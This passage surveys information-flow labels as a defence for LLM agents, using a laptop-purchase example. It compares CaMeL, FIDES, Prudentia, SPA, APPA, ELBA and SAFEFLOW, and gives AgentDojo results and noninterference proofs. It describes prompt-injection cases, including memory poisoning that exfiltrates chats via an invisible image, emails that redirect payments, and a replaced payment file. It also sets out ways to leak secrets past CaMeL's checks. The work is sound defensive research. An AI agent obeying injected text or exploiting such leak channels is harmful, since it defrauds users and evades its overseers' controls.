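A difference in vocabulary is harder to notice than a missing label, because the message looks properly labelled. "Confidential" may exclude everyone but employees at the company, yet include subcontractors at the supplier. A translation is safe only if everyone who can read the data under the new label could also read it under the old one, so a round trip may leave the label stricter but never looser. Suppose the company has four levels (public, partners, staff and finance) and the supplier has only two (open and closed). Data for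 partners has to become closed. When closed data comes back, the company can't tell which of its three upper levels the data started from, so the only safe translation is finance. Most of the company's staff then can't read a document that was originally open to partners. The company can avoid this by never sending the supplier anything above the partners level, so that "closed" can safely be translated back to "partners".

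### Labels and truth

A common and correct objection is that labels track where data came from, not whether it is true or harmless. If a clerk mistypes an account number in the supplier file, the wrong number still has a trusted label. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own design, which can limit a compromised agent's reports to a fixed list of answers but can't stop the agent from picking a false one.

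Code can establish where data came from, even though nothing in the system can reliably establish whether the data is true. A label can help stop the fraudulent payment just by recording that the new account number came from outside, whereas a filter that judges content would have to recognise that the number is false.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A malicious document or website caused the app to save an attacker's instructions in its Memories feature, which the app treated as a trusted source of the user's preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. If the saved text had been labeled "outside document", the software would have had a reason not to trust it, without anyone having to judge whether the text was dangerous.

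The reply holds only if whoever assigns the first label gets it right. If the company marks its supplier file as trusted but lets suppliers edit their own entries through a web form, every later calculation will be correct and the money will still go to whatever account someone enters in the form.

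## Agent designs that enforce labels

Under the strict rule for labels, an agent that has read one web page can no longer take any action that requires trusted data. Most designs that make labels workable therefore keep outside text away from the model that chooses actions. They differ in how much that model may learn about the text and in who can lift a restriction afterwards.

### Planning without reading the mail

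In April 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two language models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and calls tools but never reads outside text. The other, the quarantined model, reads outside text but has no tools. When a tool fetches a supplier's email, ordinary code stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name, say *mail*. The planner can have the quarantined model extract the price from *mail*. Code stores the result in a second variable, *price*, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading the number. Willison let the planner read the quarantined model's output only when it was tightly restricted, such as a choice from a fixed set of email categories.

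An instruction hidden in the email can then mislead only a model that cannot carry it out. But the pattern doesn't restrict which variable goes into which tool. Girrens and Wang point out that a plan can follow exactly the steps the user intended and still pass an attacker's value to a sensitive tool. If the planner asks for the account number in *mail* and pays that account, the fraudulent payment goes through even though the planner never read the email.

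Two designs from 2025 close this gap by labelling the variables. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner turns the request into a complete program before any outside data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its origin and permitted recipients, and checks each tool call against that tool's policy before making it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are not the unforgeable tokens mentioned earlier.) The guarantee depends on every tool's policy being correct, and researchers have since found flaws in the tracking itself.

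FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the planner receives the result of one step before choosing the next. It hides untrusted results in variables and maintains a single label for everything the planner has read. The planner may open a variable, but its label then becomes as strict as the variable's, which limits its later actions. CaMeL's planner cannot do this because it finishes planning before the first result arrives.

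Kolluri and colleagues state the check in FIDES as follows. Let ℓ be the label of the planner's context when it calls a tool f, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the arguments. The tool's policy sets a limit π_f for the context and a limit πᵢ for each argument. The call goes ahead if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i.

Otherwise the software blocks it or asks a person.

### The laptops in FIDES

Suppose the buyer asks a single FIDES agent to pay a named supplier for the 40 laptops, at the price in the supplier's email, if that price is within the ceiling. The payment tool requires a trusted context and a trusted account number, but accepts an untrusted amount. The tool's code compares the amount with the ceiling, so the planner never needs the $60,000.

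| Step | What the planner sees | Trust label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the buyer's request | The full text | Trusted |
| Fetch the supplier's email | The name *mail* | Untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model extract the price from *mail* | The name *price* | Untrusted |
| Look up the named supplier in the supplier file | The account number | Trusted |
| Pay *price* to that account | The name *receipt* | Untrusted |

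The last call passes the check because the planner has read nothing from outside and the account number came from the company's file. If the planner had taken the account number from *mail*, the number would have carried an untrusted label and the check would have stopped the payment.

If the buyer instead writes "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the planner can't make a plan without opening *mail*. Opening it makes the planner's context untrusted, so every payment then needs a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. The original purchase would also have been data-dependent if the planner had to compare the price with the ceiling itself. Moving the comparison into the payment tool avoided this, but added that code to the trusted computing base.

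FIDES protects the ceiling less strongly than the account. In the policies that Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool that sends data out may run if all the recipients are allowed to read the data, or if the planner's context is trusted. A planner that has read no outside text is therefore allowed to email the $60,000 ceiling to the supplier. This is reasonable if the planner makes no mistakes, and both FIDES and CaMeL assume that the planner's model, the user and the tools can be trusted. If an attacker wrote every model's output, neither design would keep the ceiling secret.

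### What labels cost, and what they save

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. Attackers' instructions appear in the emails, files and web pages that the tools return. In early evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES, labels reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30%.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair. The labelled agents had to finish without any help, while the unprotected agents acted as if somebody had approved everything they did. In practice, developers of unprotected agents have them ask before consequential actions. The researchers therefore count how often a person would have to step in. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that fail the policy check. Then, for n tasks,

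TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n

HITL load = the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks.

TCR stands for task completion rate and HITL for human in the loop. TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes with no approvals. For an agent without labels, v(τ) counts every consequential call.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and the policies. The planner must justify opening a variable, and it can request the user's endorsement of the contents first. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. The table gives average results over five repetitions on AgentDojo for two of the four models tested.

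| Agent | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: TCR, unlimited approvals | GPT-4o: HITL load | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: TCR, unlimited approvals | GPT-5: HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Same agent, asks only if a label check fails | 38.4% | 72.2% | 39.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
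| Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the agent without labels completed with 52. This is the best evidence so far that labels can reduce work as well as add to it. But the result depends on the model. With GPT-4o, knowing the policies made the agent worse at working alone than plain FIDES. With o3-mini and o4-mini, knowing the policies helped by 9 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

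The HITL load excludes failed tasks, so an agent that failed every task would have a load of zero. FIDES needed only 7.8 approvals with GPT-4o, but it also completed far fewer tasks than the agent without labels.

Prudentia also costs more to run than the simple labelled agent. With GPT-4o, the average task cost between 0.4 and 1.1 US cents for the simple labelled agent, depending on the setting, and between 3.9 and 6.3 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

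These AgentDojo runs did not measure security. Kolluri and colleagues assume that every attack fails because either a check blocks the harmful call or a person reviews and rejects it. The assumption about human review is doubtful because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. The researchers ran attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Injections diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals on WASP, but the benchmark has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the planner to read what others have written, so they are the easiest kind of task for this design.

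### Checking the whole plan first

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep data between requests. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving stored data, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, displaying a result, branching and looping. A checker then works out the label of every value in the plan before any tool runs. For a step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, the label is

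label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

where pc is the label of the conditions that led to the step. This catches implicit flows. If the plan says "if *price* is at most the ceiling, pay", then everything inside the branch depends on *price* and is untrusted.

If a plan fails, SPA ends the request without telling the planner why, so that the planner can't keep adjusting a bad plan until it passes. Unlike FIDES, SPA does not trust the tools, and it can run them in sealed containers with no network access. It does trust the user's request and the policies.

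In 949 attacked runs on AgentDojo with one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, SPA's label checks reduced the number of successful attacks from four, all in a single banking task, to none. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all attacks, so this benchmark shows little about what the labels add. On the version with tasks spread over several requests, the success rate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The remaining successes included two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang consider the attack a weak test of delayed injections. Even when they showed the planner the stored data itself, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

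The checker caused the large drop in completed tasks described earlier by rejecting about 53% of plans on the ordinary benchmark. It rejected so many partly because SPA applies a single trust requirement to a whole tool call. FIDES can accept an untrusted amount alongside a trusted account number, whereas SPA would reject the laptop payment because of the amount alone. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate requirement for each argument as a future improvement.

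The memory worked better. When an earlier request had stored the data that a later one needed, the agent retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks and 95.4% without them. Including cases where the earlier request had failed to store anything lowers these rates to 73.4% and 80.1%.

SPA also has a mode that hides tool descriptions from the planner, since a malicious tool's description could contain an injection. The planner instead plans with hypothetical tools, and software then searches for real ones that match. This search failed in about three quarters of runs, and with label checks on, the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks.

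### What to do after a refusal

An agent whose call is refused may reword it and try again, or read more to look for another way. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that more reading cannot help when the agent's label is too strict for the call, because labels only become stricter. When their monitor, APPA, refuses a call, it gives the agent a list of options that the company has approved in advance.

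The monitor checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it computes the label the agent would have afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads and sends in one step, such as one that emails a summary of the ledger to a supplier. A check of the agent's current label would allow the email, which would already have been sent by the time a later check ran. After the call, the monitor checks what the tool returned before the model reads it.

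When the first check fails, several remedies are possible. If the policy requires some earlier action, such as recording a budget approval, the agent can do that first. An authority can approve this one call, exactly as written, without relaxing any label for later calls. A trusted program can transform the data, for example by removing the secret part. If reading something would restrict the agent, a temporary copy of the agent can read it instead. The copy reads the supplier's email, takes on the email's label and returns one item from a fixed list, such as "in stock" or "not in stock". The software then discards the copy, and the original agent's label is unchanged.

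APPA assumes that an attacker may control the model, so the model can only choose among these remedies. The company must trust the monitor, the tools' declared labels, the transforming programs and the authorities. An authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. If it is another model, APPA guarantees only that this second model can't approve anything outside the limits set for it. An attacker who fools it can still get approval within those limits.

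Kravchenko and colleagues report 6,600 test episodes on simulated company workflows and on a benchmark from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. APPA kept between 64.2% and 91% utility, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that used it. If those episodes were independent, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind would probably be below about 0.23%. An attacker who studied the policy first might succeed more often.

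### Subagents that keep their tools

A quarantined model can't look anything up. If the supplier's email refers to a specification on the supplier's website, the planner has to anticipate this and have the specification fetched. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) removes this limitation with programming-language techniques that predate language models.

In ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, developers write the whole application in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. A program whose type is "integer" can compute a number but cannot write a file or send a message. To call an agent, the developer supplies instructions, a list of functions the agent may use and the expected result type. The model responds with a program. If the program has the wrong type, the compiler rejects it before anything runs, and the model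 tries again. The program may call other agents, under the same limits or stricter ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain such agents.

For information flow they reuse LIO, a Haskell library with the disjunction-category labels described earlier. LIO maintains a running label for each computation and checks it whenever the computation tries to write. The coordinator can have a subagent read the supplier's email and draft a reply in an isolated block. Reading the email makes the subagent untrusted, so it can call only tools that accept untrusted callers. It can fetch the specification but cannot pay. Its draft comes back in a labelled container, which the coordinator can pass to a sending tool without opening it. The company has to trust the compiler, the library and the policies, but not the models.

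Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With policies on and no attack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks, depending on the model, and ELBA completed 8 to 10. Without policies, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 and ELBA 14 to 18. ELBA took about three times as long because its agents call the model again as data comes in. The two systems enforced different policies, so part of the gap in completed tasks may come from the policies rather than the architecture.

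All 105 of AgentDojo's standard attacks failed against both systems, with or without policies, because recent models did not follow the injected instructions. To test the labels, Zhou and colleagues altered ELBA so that any subagent that received an injection got only the attacker's text as its instructions. This test comes much closer to the assumption that an attacker controls the model. Between 16% and 42% of the injections then succeeded without policies, depending on the model. None succeeded in 2,940 runs with policies, once the researchers had discounted 29 that they judged the benchmark to have scored wrongly. The policies also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

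### One number for secrecy and trust

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for agents that share resources, including agents that read screenshots. The protocol replaces the two parts of a label, trust and secrecy, with a single numeric level for each participant and each piece of information. A lower number means both more trusted and more secret. Information starts with the level of its source. A participant may act on information at its own level. It may read information with a higher number but not act on it, and it cannot see information with a lower number.

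This is simpler than a product of two labels, but it can't describe everything in the purchase. The company's published delivery address would need a low number because it is trusted and a high one because it is public. A quotation from the supplier has the opposite problem because it is confidential but untrusted.

SAFEFLOW handles such cases with a verifier, which may change the level of any information or participant. The verifier is a language model, so ordinary code can no longer do the checking alone. It decides whether a change is safe based on the content, the user's task and the history.

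Li and colleagues tested ten models on 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, applications and desktops. Without SAFEFLOW, the agents took an unsafe action in 56% to 79% of scenarios. With it, they took none and completed 92% to 99% correctly. It is hard to credit the labels for this, because the user and the environment both began at level 3 and the agent at level 2. The rules therefore treated the user's instructions and a hostile pop-up alike, as information to read but not act on. Something else must have distinguished them, presumably the verifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. SAFEFLOW agents also refused every request in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, but a label recording a request's source cannot show that the request itself is harmful.

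Another 25 scenarios tested whether two to five agents working at once could share a document or a device without interfering with each other. GPT-4.1 completed all 25 with SAFEFLOW's locks and scheduling, but only one without them. The scenarios did not test whether a secret could pass from one agent to another.

### When only the messages are visible

All these designs need control over how the agent runs, which the company has for its own agents but not for the supplier's sales agent. Maris requires less access because it uses reference monitors to check the messages between agents. A monitor can deliver or block a message based on its content, sender and intended recipient, without any information about how the sender produced it. The company has to trust the monitor, the policy and the network that prevents agents from communicating in any other way.

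A monitor in this position can enforce who may send messages to whom and restrict the form of those messages, for instance by accepting only a number as a price. It can also label an agent's messages by applying the rule for a model's output to everything the agent has received and anything it could have obtained unobserved by the monitor. For a reader agent that the company runs in a sealed environment, the only unobserved inputs are its initial instructions and data. The sales agent's unobserved inputs are unknown, so its replies count as untrusted. The monitor also cannot control what the sales agent does with data after delivery, so the company should send it only what the supplier may use freely.

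Labelling messages this way causes label creep. FIDES can allow a payment after an email has arrived because it records that the planner saw only a variable's name. A monitor that sees only messages would have to treat the agent as having read the email. As before, the remedy is to share less. In the purchase example, the payments agent would get the account number directly from the supplier file and receive no messages from the reader.

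None of the experiments included two organisations with secrets from each other, so they offer little evidence about this situation. The tests of FIDES, CaMeL, Prudentia and SPA each involved one agent, sometimes with a quarantined helper. ELBA's subagents all worked for one user inside one program.

### Adoption

As of April 2026, trust labels were little used outside research. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 papers and 21 production systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. Eight of the papers proposed some form of trust or data labelling, but none of the systems offered it. Sixteen systems let users set boundaries such as permitted directories, 15 asked for approval at runtime, and 14 let users write policies. Microsoft researchers helped develop FIDES and Prudentia, but GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's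 own code editor relied on approvals when Kolluri and colleagues described it. It ran read-only tools freely and asked the user about the rest.

Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of labels to a mismatch with how users think, since few people reason about their files in terms of lattices. This explanation fits their definition, in which users label the data themselves, better than it fits FIDES or APPA, where a developer or administrator can set the labels once and users need never see them. A product could likewise track labels internally without showing them, so the count of zero does not rule out such products. The drop in completed tasks and the work of writing a policy for every tool seem at least as likely to have deterred companies.

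The case for labels may grow stronger as people tire of approval prompts. Wang and colleagues observe that a single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of these prompts, and that some products respond by offering an "always allow" button, which removes the check. Automatic label checks could replace many of the prompts, but someone must first label the sources and write the policies.

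## Noninterference: the guarantee that labels are meant to give

A label check examines one message or payment at a time, but the company wants assurance about the whole purchase. Nothing the supplier receives should depend on the ceiling, and nothing in an email should affect the account number. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer formalized this kind of requirement as noninterference. A system has this property if changing its protected inputs does not affect what a given observer sees.

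### Two ceilings, one supplier

Let h be the protected input, l all the other input, and obs(h, l) everything the observer sees when the system runs on them. If the inputs fully determine what the system does, noninterference requires

obs(h, l) = obs(h′, l) for all h, h′ and l.

In the ceiling example, the observer is the supplier and h is the ceiling. Suppose the supplier quotes $62,000 and the coordinator always counters with 95% of the ceiling. The supplier reads "$57,000" if the ceiling is $60,000 and "$61,750" if it is $65,000. These views differ, so the system violates noninterference. A coordinator that always counters with 8% less than the quotation satisfies noninterference, because its counteroffer doesn't depend on the ceiling.

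Even a coordinator that only tells the supplier whether $62,000 is acceptable violates the definition, since the answer is no under one ceiling and yes under the other. To give that answer, the company has to make a deliberate exception.

The same formula expresses integrity when h is the supplier's email, which an attacker may have written, and the observer sees only the account field of the payment order. Suppose the buyer has already named the supplier. If the company runs the purchase once with an ordinary quotation and once with an email announcing new bank details, the account must be the same both times. The email may still change the price, because this observer doesn't see it.

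Labels let one statement cover both readings. An observer is a level n in the lattice and sees exactly the data whose labels may flow to n. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) build labels from two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted. An observer at {U} sees everything that is not secret, which is what the supplier might see. An observer at {S} sees everything, including secrets, that no outside text has influenced. A theorem that holds at every level therefore protects both the ceiling and the account.

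### Why one log is not enough

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for a requirement on the set of a system's executions, rather than on each execution alone. "The company never pays an account outside its supplier file" is a requirement on each execution, because a single bad payment violates it. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because showing a violation requires comparing two executions.

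If a log shows the supplier quoting $62,000 and the coordinator countering with $57,000, it could have come from either the coordinator that counters with 95% of its ceiling or a harmless one that counters every quotation with $57,000. Even a message containing the ceiling itself, $60,000, would not prove a leak if the coordinator would have written the same message under any ceiling. A second run with the same quotation and a ceiling of $65,000 would distinguish the two coordinators, because only the first would change its counteroffer.

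In real use the company has one ceiling and never sees the second run. It can replay the purchase with another ceiling in a test environment. Differing supplier views would then prove a leak, at least if the system is deterministic, but matching views would rule one out only for the two runs compared. Label checks avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter rule, whose violation can be detected in a single run. The rule is that nothing carrying the ceiling's label may go into a message to the supplier. If the checks catch every flow, the supplier's view is the same whatever the ceiling is. The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a thank-you note from a coordinator that has read the ceiling.

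*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same difficulty affects people who vet a tool before agents may use it. Its example is a mail skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions. The code always sends a message, and the instructions tell the model what to put in it. One version prescribes a fixed template, while another tells the model to copy in a credential that it has read elsewhere. The code and interface are identical, so a reviewer who examines only those will give both versions the same verdict. *PACE* proves that if an attacker can produce a situation in which the second version leaks the credential, no sound admission procedure limited to this evidence can waive the runtime checks for either version. The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions, and it does not apply to a reviewer whose evidence distinguishes the two versions. The conditions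 are plausible, however, because a natural-language instruction can be reworded in endless ways.

### When the same input gives different replies

A language model normally samples its output, so two runs with the same ceiling may produce different emails. The definition then has to compare probabilities:

P(view | h, l) = P(view | h′, l) for every possible view.

Suppose the coordinator calls its offer final in 30% of runs when the ceiling is $60,000 and in 50% of runs when it is $65,000. The supplier could receive either kind of reply under either ceiling, so even one log from each proves nothing. The leak is in the frequencies. Statistical distance measures its size as half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

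Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|, summed over all views q.

Here the distance is half the sum of 20 and 20, or 20 percentage points. If the supplier had thought the two ceilings equally likely, one reply would let it guess the right ceiling 60% of the time instead of 50%.

Li and colleagues use a version that allows a distance of up to δ for every pair of secrets and every context an attacker might supply. They treat it as a standard for comparison and don't claim that PACE meets it. They also point out that a finite sample can never conclusively establish a violation. It can provide strong evidence, but detecting small leaks takes many runs. By a rough calculation, a 20-point difference could be distinguished from chance after about 50 runs with each ceiling, while a 1-point difference would take about 19,000. Those runs would test only one pair of ceilings and one email from the supplier.

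### Runs that never finish

Whether a label check stops a run can depend on the secret. Most information-flow proofs allow this and establish only termination-insensitive noninterference. For a deterministic system, this means that if two runs differ only in the secret and both finish, the observer sees the same thing in each.

The right condition is less obvious for a system that samples. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing the probabilities among finished runs only, and found that this was wrong. Suppose the model drafts a friendly email or a terse one with equal probability, and the software stops the run if the draft is terse and the ceiling is above $62,000. With a ceiling of $60,000, every run finishes and half the emails are friendly. With a ceiling of $65,000, only the runs with friendly drafts finish, so all the emails are friendly. The comparison would report a leak through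 the wording, even though the ceiling affected only whether a run finished.

They therefore ask whether the two distributions are compatible. Let μ and ν give the probability of each view under the two ceilings, adding up to less than 1 if some runs never finish. The distributions are compatible if there is a third one, ω, whose total is at most 1 and which satisfies

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every view q.

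In other words, letting more runs finish could make the two distributions equal. In the example, ω gives each kind of email 50%. If every run finishes under both ceilings, compatible distributions must already be equal.

Compatibility also limits how far apart the two distributions can be. The smallest possible ω gives each view the larger of its two probabilities, so these larger values must add up to at most 1. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. Adding this up over all views gives

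Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d_μ + d_ν) / 2,

where d is the probability that a run never finishes. If 4% of runs fail to finish under one ceiling and 6% under the other, the distance is at most 5 percentage points. The following case reaches that limit.

| What the supplier receives | Ceiling of $60,000 | Ceiling of $65,000 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counter-offer | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| A refusal | 40% | 34% | 40% |
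| Nothing, because the run never finishes | 4% | 6% | not counted |

The larger values add up to exactly 100%. If the second ceiling had led to a counter-offer in 65% of runs and a refusal in 29%, the larger values would have added up to 105%, and the system would have violated the property.

The bound leaves out what the supplier might learn from silence. If the supplier can tell an abandoned negotiation from a slow one, the last row counts as a view too, and the distance is then 6 points. The bound also applies to only one run, so a supplier that can provoke many runs may learn more.

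### LLMbda: a language in which every agent has the guarantee

To prove noninterference, researchers need an exact description of what an agent does. Garby and colleagues provide one with LLMbda, a small programming language for writing an agent's harness, the software around its model. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. Every value carries a label. The program also has a current conversation with the model, which is a list of messages with a single label for the whole list. Four operations act on it:

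- **Send** adds a message. The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and every label inside the message.
- **Receive** samples the model's reply to the conversation so far. The reply may be code, which the interpreter then runs.
- **Fork** carries out a computation on a copy of the conversation and afterwards restores the original. The result keeps its label.
- **Clear** empties the conversation, so that its old label no longer applies.

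A programmer can use these operations to write the dual-LLM pattern as an ordinary function instead of building it into the system's architecture. In the purchase, the coordinator's program could get the price as follows.

| Step | Label of the current conversation | What the program has |
|---|---|---|
| Send the buyer's request | Trusted | No price yet |
| Fork, then clear the copy | Trusted | No price yet |
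| Send the supplier's email with a request for the price | Untrusted | No price yet |
| Receive the reply | Untrusted | An untrusted price |
| End the fork | Trusted | The same untrusted price |

The main conversation never contains the email, so the model can still choose actions that require trust. If the program later sends the price itself to the main conversation, the whole conversation becomes untrusted.

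To catch implicit flows, the interpreter also keeps a program-counter label for the conditions that led to the current step, as SPA's checker does. Inside a branch that runs only if the ceiling is above $62,000, this label is secret. When the model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. Every part of a plan that the model writes after reading the supplier's email is therefore untrusted.

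The program-counter label also restricts sending. Suppose that the conversation is public and that the program instructs the model to be generous if the ceiling is above $62,000, and otherwise sends no instruction. In both cases it then requests an email to the supplier. If the ceiling is above $62,000, the interpreter stops the run as soon as the program tries to send the instruction. If the interpreter instead let the instruction through and marked the conversation secret, the supplier would get an email only when the ceiling was $62,000 or lower, so the email's arrival would reveal that the ceiling was low. Whether the run stops still depends on the ceiling, so the guarantee has to be termination-insensitive.

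The main theorem covers every observer level and every program in the language, including agents that have a model write code and then run it. If two starting points look the same to an observer, the distributions of what that observer sees at the end are compatible. The proof constructs the required ω from a modified interpreter, which replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as its label puts it out of the observer's sight. Each view is at least as likely under this interpreter as under the real one, because skipped computations can't get stuck. The modified interpreter also treats both ceilings alike, because it skips whatever depends on them. Its distribution, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, therefore dominates both real distributions. Garby and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, which verifies proofs mechanically. The theorems describe the same Lean program that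 runs the agents, but the proof doesn't cover the network call to the model.

The theorem does not assume that the model is honest, competent or deterministic, but it does treat each reply as a random draw that depends only on the conversation the model receives. If a provider's model remembered earlier conversations, this assumption would fail, and clearing a conversation would not remove an email's influence. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Somebody still has to label those sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. If a plan endorses untrusted data, the integrity guarantee becomes weaker, but a second theorem, which they call insulated noninterference, shows that the protection of secrets remains intact.

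### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL lacks this property for two reasons. The first is the implicit flow that Denning described, in which even a branch the program skips can reveal information. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "high" and changes it to "low" only if the ceiling is at most $62,000. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if the program makes this change. With a higher ceiling, the flag stays public, so a later step may email the supplier based on its value.

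The other leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter. CaMeL tracks labels while it runs a plan, but if the plan fails, ordinary Python code starts another attempt with clean labels. Whether a policy check stopped the attempt can depend on a secret, so a retry can leak one bit. A termination-insensitive guarantee allows one such bit, but the loop can leak more because each attempt can depend on the result of the last. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of the 201 possible ceilings between $50,000 and $70,000 in steps of $100. CaMeL's developers try to limit the leak by censoring error messages, but offer no formal guarantee. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extend CaMeL to several agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and acknowledge that their version inherits the branch problem. Their version avoids the retry leak because it never retries a failed run.

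Neither leak involved a bad label or a careless policy. A company should therefore examine the boundary of the tracked system. Anything that reacts to a run's outcome without carrying the run's labels should count as outside that boundary. This could be a retry loop, a scheduler, or an employee who restarts failed jobs with a slightly different request.

With the loop inside, if an attempt reads an untrusted file and then fails, every later plan is also untrusted because it depends on that failure. Randori, the test agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, therefore first tries out its code on made-up data. During these trial runs, its file-reading tool returns a placeholder and its payment tool does nothing. Once the code runs without errors, the model writes a final version, which runs once on the real data and is not retried if it fails.

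### Weaker guarantees

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) claims explicit secrecy for FIDES, which is a weaker property than noninterference, although Garby and colleagues at one point describe FIDES as having a noninterference theorem for a single agent loop. Explicit secrecy applies to one fixed sequence of steps at a time and requires that changing the secrets not change what those steps do to public data. A tool that copied the ceiling into a message to the supplier would violate it. A planner could still use the ceiling to choose between sending "yes" and sending "no", because each message is the same under every ceiling and the property doesn't cover the choice between them.

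Costa and colleagues made this concession deliberately, because full noninterference would forbid almost every publicly visible action in their loop after a tool had read a secret. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, an earlier system that tracks data on phones, accept the same compromise. Their proof also assumes a deterministic model and applies to a single loop that queries the model, calls a tool or finishes. Developers can plug different planners and tools into that loop, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs has a different structure. Garby and colleagues object that choices can leak information efficiently when a model generates code, since a short program can make hundreds of yes-or-no choices and pass on a whole secret. This objection is weaker for FIDES when its planner has read no outside text, because no attacker is then steering the choices.

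CaMeL aims at control-flow integrity, which concerns the sequence of tool calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it to mean that an agent may make only the calls that a plan allows, and that only trusted input may determine the plan. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. If the plan is to buy at once when the quotation is below $58,000 and otherwise to ask another supplier, whether the company buys at once depends on the price in the email. Noninterference would rule this out unless the company endorsed the price. The protection that control-flow integrity gives the company therefore depends on how many branches the plan contains.

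### The banking test

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine 16 user tasks with nine injection attacks. They ran each pairing of task and attack three times on each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. They also ran CaMeL on two of the models, with and without its policy checks.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
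|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

(Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not complete, so its totals are smaller.)

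In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed what it read and paid. Removing the agent's ability to endorse blocked this attack, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo. The researchers regard the case as beyond any defence based on information flow, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

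Counting all 1,296 of Randori's runs makes the labels look more effective than they are. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a plan written for the user's task would not contain the calls the attacker needs, so planning before reading is normally enough to stop the attack. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successful attacks. Two attacks on CaMeL without policies did succeed in the group of 97, on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The model had written a plan with a branch for every tool, which allowed almost anything, so the attacker's file could choose among the branches without violating control-flow integrity.

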